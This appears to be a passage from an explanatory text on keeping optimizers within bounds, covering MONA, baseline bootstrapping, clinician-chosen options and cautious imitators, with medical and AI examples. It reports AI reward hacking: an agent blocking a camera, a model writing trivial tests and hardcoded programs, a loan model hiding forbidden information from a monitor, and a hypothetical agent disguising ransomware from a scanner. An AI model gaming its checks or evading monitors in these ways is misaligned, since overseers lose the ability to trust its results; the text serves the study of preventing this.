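Testing a claim of a large benefit therefore takes relatively few patients. Suppose that in a trial with 100 patients in each group, 22 die with usual treatment and 20 with the program. The estimated benefit is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 13. The interval excludes the original claim of 14 points, but the program could still be modestly helpful or harmful. Detecting a fall from 22% to 20% would take about 6,500 patients in each group, so the overseer would have to decide whether a possible benefit of 2 points justifies a trial of about 13,000 patients.

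If doctors followed the program's advice for only half the patients, a true fall from 22% to 8% might appear as a fall from 22% to 15%. The trial would then need almost five times as many patients. The same dilution occurs if the program and the doctors already agree about half the patients, so randomizing only the cases where they disagree is more efficient.

Researchers should decide in advance when they will check the results. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a difference reaches the 5% level, a useless program has about a 14% chance of seeming to have an effect. Small early stages can also miss rare harms. If none of 100 patients suffers a particular complication, its true rate could still be about 3%.

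## Should an optimizer be kept to strategies its overseers understand?

An overseer can only test a deviation after noticing it. *MONA*, the paper that introduced the camera-blocking agent, proposes preventing some deviations instead. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if people can't tell a brilliant strategy from a bad one, developers should train a system so that it has no incentive to adopt strategies people can't understand. They accept that the system will then miss some strategies that would have worked.

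### Why not just fix exploits as they appear?

Developers usually deal with an exploit by changing the reward once they notice it. This approach fails if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad, and it can make exploits harder to find. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit and discovers it can send ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code. If the developers then train the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

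In a blog post about the research, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Other researchers try to widen that area, for example by giving human judges better tools. MONA instead removes the agent's incentive to use strategies that people can't evaluate.

The method targets multi-step exploits, in which two or more actions together earn a reward that they would not earn separately. Blocking the camera, for example, earns a reward only if the agent then pushes both blocks into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues assume that people can judge a single action more easily than a long plan, and that a single bad action usually does less harm.

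Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how often strategies that people can't understand are good. In the two-step example, an overseer who can't tell whether the sensor is correct should allow acts like the odd one only if more than 85% of them are sound. It may be reasonable to assume this in Go, where the reward is exactly right, but not for a system with a doubtful reward.

### How MONA changes the objective

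MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) and ordinary reinforcement learning both choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximizes a sum of two terms, but they differ in the second term.

| | Reward now | Value of later consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s, a) | Expected value of γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the later rewards |
| MONA | r(s, a) | A(s, a), the overseer's approval |

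Training with MONA repeats three steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be later, without checking what it actually leads to.
3. The training algorithm makes the action more or less likely, using only the immediate reward and the overseer's prediction.

Later rewards never affect how the algorithm scores earlier actions. In the two-step example, the sensor's later reading no longer counts, so the agent learns the odd act only if the overseer predicts that the act's later benefit exceeds the 7 points it gives up at first.

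An agent trained this way can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is an accurate forecast of how well an expert would do after each possible action, an agent that maximizes the MONA objective will earn at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can improve on the expert's choice at every step, but it values each action as if the expert would take over afterwards. It may therefore reject a plan that succeeds only after several unfamiliar actions in a row.

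### An agent that wrote its own tests

In the code-testing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on short programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, then a program to solve it. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

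The researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, but only ordinary training counted the reward for the program towards the decision about which tests to write.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while MONA's agent wrote one that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent often wrote programs that returned a fixed answer.

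Across ten training runs per method, the ordinary agent earned more training reward, but MONA's agent did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held out. An overseer who saw only the training reward would have chosen the agent that did worse on those tests.

The experiment was somewhat artificial because Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA only removed the incentive to replace reasonable tests with trivial ones, and did not reward the model for thorough tests.

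A third experiment, on loan applications, had a similar result. Ordinary training taught a language model to use forbidden information without alerting a monitor, but training with MONA did not.

### How the exploit appears as the horizon lengthens

In the camera experiment, the researchers varied the horizon more widely, from one step to the full 50. They calculated approval from a policy that already did the task properly, pushing one block into the hole. With this approval, the one-step agent learned the intended behaviour, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera from more of their starting positions.

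The researchers then added random errors to the approval, to imitate a less reliable overseer. Agents with short horizons often failed to complete the task, but even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the exploit. In another version, blocking the camera took two or three blocks instead of one, so longer horizons were safe. But an overseer who doesn't know what the exploit is won't know how many steps it takes, and so can't be sure which horizon is safe.

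MONA also removed an exploit that an agent had already learned, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the exploit. The researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA taught it the intended behaviour instead.

The researchers could calculate the approval here because they already knew the right solution, so these results do not show that people could supply good approval for a harder task.

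### Exploits return when approval depends on outcomes

Basing approval on what happens after an action can bring back an exploit, even when the agent optimizes only one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by having a frozen model finish the task after the agent's first step and using the frozen model's reward as the agent's approval. The exploit returned because the agent could get more approval by influencing what the frozen model did next.

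According to Farquhar and colleagues, the safest and most restrictive form of approval is to judge an action by whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive form is to judge whether the action seems useful if the agent continues the task. An overseer could instead consult a prediction market, but traders might foresee that an exploit will score well and bid up its price without disclosing that it is an exploit. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out every action and rewards the result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

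This rules out some attractive rewards. For example, the sepsis reward that Tan and colleagues learned from discharge summaries would not count as approval, because the doctors who wrote the summaries already knew how their patients had done.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA, because people did not foresee its value.

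MONA also leaves single-step exploits possible. In the code-testing experiment, an agent could write a program that recognized each test and returned a stored answer. The penalty for long programs, not MONA, discouraged this. The agent still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer. A developer can limit the damage by using smaller steps, though it may be hard to know how small they need to be for a very capable system.

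MONA also doesn't guarantee that multi-step exploits will disappear, because each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also discuss Richard Ngo's 2020 concern that an agent may develop long-term goals of its own and choose an action now that commits it to them later. MONA's training doesn't reward this, but it could still happen.

In 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised developers to monitor for exploits first, and to consider MONA earlier only where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. Researchers have since caught coding agents in more elaborate exploits, such as the table of stored answers that passed for a compiler. But people could still recognize that exploit by reading the code, so the advice may still hold.

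### Later tests and objections

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents, but few researchers appear to have tested it independently. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the original camera data, then tried replacing the ideal approval with learned approval.

| Training method | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
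|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, original data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best new run | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's learned approval was the estimated probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, minus the estimated probability that it was part of the exploit. The agent never exploited the camera, but it seldom did the task either. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once.

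We can therefore conclude little from these results about whether learned approval would be safe in a competent agent. This form of approval also requires examples of the exploit, although MONA's main attraction is that the overseer does not have to recognize exploits in advance.

In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked whether an agent would just learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One of the researchers replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might mistakenly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but still useful. This is a good answer for mistakes that are easy to see and reverse, but it is less reassuring for a very capable agent whose misleading actions the overseer never recognizes as mistakes.

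### Departing from practice only where records are ample

A medical program that learns from old records can't ask an overseer to approve millions of training actions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) propose a limit that uses only the records and the existing policy. The program counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, it takes that action exactly as often as the existing policy does. It can choose the best of the other actions.

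For example, the AI Clinician's aggressive advice for the patient recovering from heart surgery was a combination of doses that doctors had chosen in only 6 of 632 cases. With a threshold of 10, the new program would choose that combination about 1% of the time, as the doctors did, however high its estimated value. The rest of the time, it would pick the best of the options that doctors had used at least 10 times. A variant of the method may choose a rare action less often than doctors do, but never more often.

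Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's value falls short of the old one's by no more than

4V/(1 − γ) × √(2L/n) − estimated improvement

Here V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, n is the threshold, and L grows with the number of states and actions and with the confidence required. With the AI Clinician's 750 states, 25 dose combinations and discount factor of 0.99, limiting the first term to 10 points at 95% confidence would take about 17 billion records for each pairing of a state with a dose combination. The AI Clinician had an average of at most about 13 records per pairing.

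In practice, researchers therefore choose a much lower threshold and test whether it works. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used 10 because it gave the best compromise in its experiments. Laroche and colleagues tested their method in simulations, where they could measure each policy's true value, and found that it did better than existing methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The variant had no such guarantee but usually did even better.

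A minimum count protects against estimates based on too few cases, but not against biased records or a flawed reward. In the earlier example of 100 untreated and 100 treated patients, the untreated group survived more often because its members were less ill. Both options pass a threshold of 10, so the program would still advise against treatment. More records of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting the bias.

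### Offering doctors several near-equal options

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) leave the final choice to a doctor. Their program recommends every treatment whose estimated value is close to that of the best one. If the best treatment scores 80 and the margin is 5%, the program recommends any treatment that scores at least 76. On the AI Clinician's scale, before discounting, those scores correspond to 90% and 88% survival. The doctor can then choose among the recommended treatments based on side effects or the patient's wishes, which the reward leaves out.

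Tang and colleagues calculate each option's value assuming that the doctor will always choose the worst of the recommended options later. Assuming that the best treatment will follow would ignore the losses that could add up if the doctor chose a slightly worse option at every step. If each choice gave up 5% of the remaining value, only about 40% would be left after 18 steps.

A test of the method used records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with the same kind of states and rewards as the AI Clinician. At a margin of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one recommended option. The policy's estimated value was 3% or 8% below that of the single best policy, depending on the estimator. Healthier patients had more options on average, perhaps because the exact dose matters less when a patient is stable.

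The program also sometimes rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients were so ill that either choice led to a similar outcome. The records could also be misleading, since doctors give the highest doses mainly to the sickest patients. Showing a doctor both options, rather than a single recommendation, would at least give the doctor a reason to question the estimates.

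The method limits what a doctor loses by choosing a familiar treatment, but it measures that loss using the program's own estimates. If the program has overestimated every option on the list, choosing between them will not help much. If it wrongly gives the familiar treatment a low value, that treatment will not be on the list.

### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Cohen and colleagues proved that an optimizer can stay close to an imitation of people while doing something those people would never do. Their experiment with a language model shows how this happens.

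A model trained to play a teacher was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and this produced a steady stream of moderate rewards.

The researchers limited how far the teacher could depart from the original model over a whole conversation, but most of the departure came at the start. Once the conversation contained a few silences, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little to the total departure. Even the stricter limit allowed behaviour that the original model would produce in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers would behave this way even that often.

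One proposal is a more cautious imitator that considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If three models of a surgeon remain plausible and one of them assigns an incision zero probability, the imitator won't make that incision.

| | Operate | Give a drug | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 1% | 80% | 19% |
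| Model 3 | 3% | 85% | 12% |
| Cautious imitator | 0% | 80% | 10% |

The cautious imitator's probabilities add up to 90%, and it asks the surgeon for help the other 10% of the time. If Model 1 is correct, the surgeon would never operate. An optimizer kept close to the cautious imitator will not operate either, whereas an average of the three models would give operating a small probability that the optimizer could exploit.

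This guarantee holds only if the correct model is among those the imitator considers. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large system, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could limit superhuman performance. The imitator also needs an expert available to answer its requests for help, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these requests become rarer over time.

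### Matching the limit to the stakes and the feedback

| Limit | Stakes and feedback it suits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mistakes are cheap and results are quick and accurate, as in Go | Protection from a flawed reward |
| MONA | Hidden harm would be serious and outcome measures are unreliable, but people can judge single steps | Good plans that people can't foresee |
| Following practice where records are few | Mistakes are costly and results are slow, but the records are plentiful and trustworthy | Treatments that people have rarely tried |
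| Several near-equal options | A person is present who knows things the records omit, and the options differ little in value | Some estimated value, in exchange for choice |
| A cautious imitator that asks for help | Some actions would be unacceptable, new situations are likely, and an expert has time to answer | Speed, and most strategies experts would never use |

An overseer can combine these limits, for example by having a sepsis program follow doctors' practice where records are few and offer several options where there are many. That would have blocked much of the AI Clinician's advice that was based on only a handful of cases. It would also have let the doctors of the man with lung cancer choose less aggressive care, if that was among the options. It would not have corrected for unrecorded differences between patients, so the program would still need a randomized trial.

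Trading is a harder case, because results arrive quickly but can be misleading for years. Heath suggests testing MONA on trading systems that might learn to lower their measured risk while increasing their real exposure to a crash. But approval could fail if an overseer judged trades one at a time, and such an overseer might have approved every trade made by Lo's hypothetical fund, which bought falling stocks. To catch the danger, the overseer would have to base approval on how much the fund's whole position would lose in a crash.
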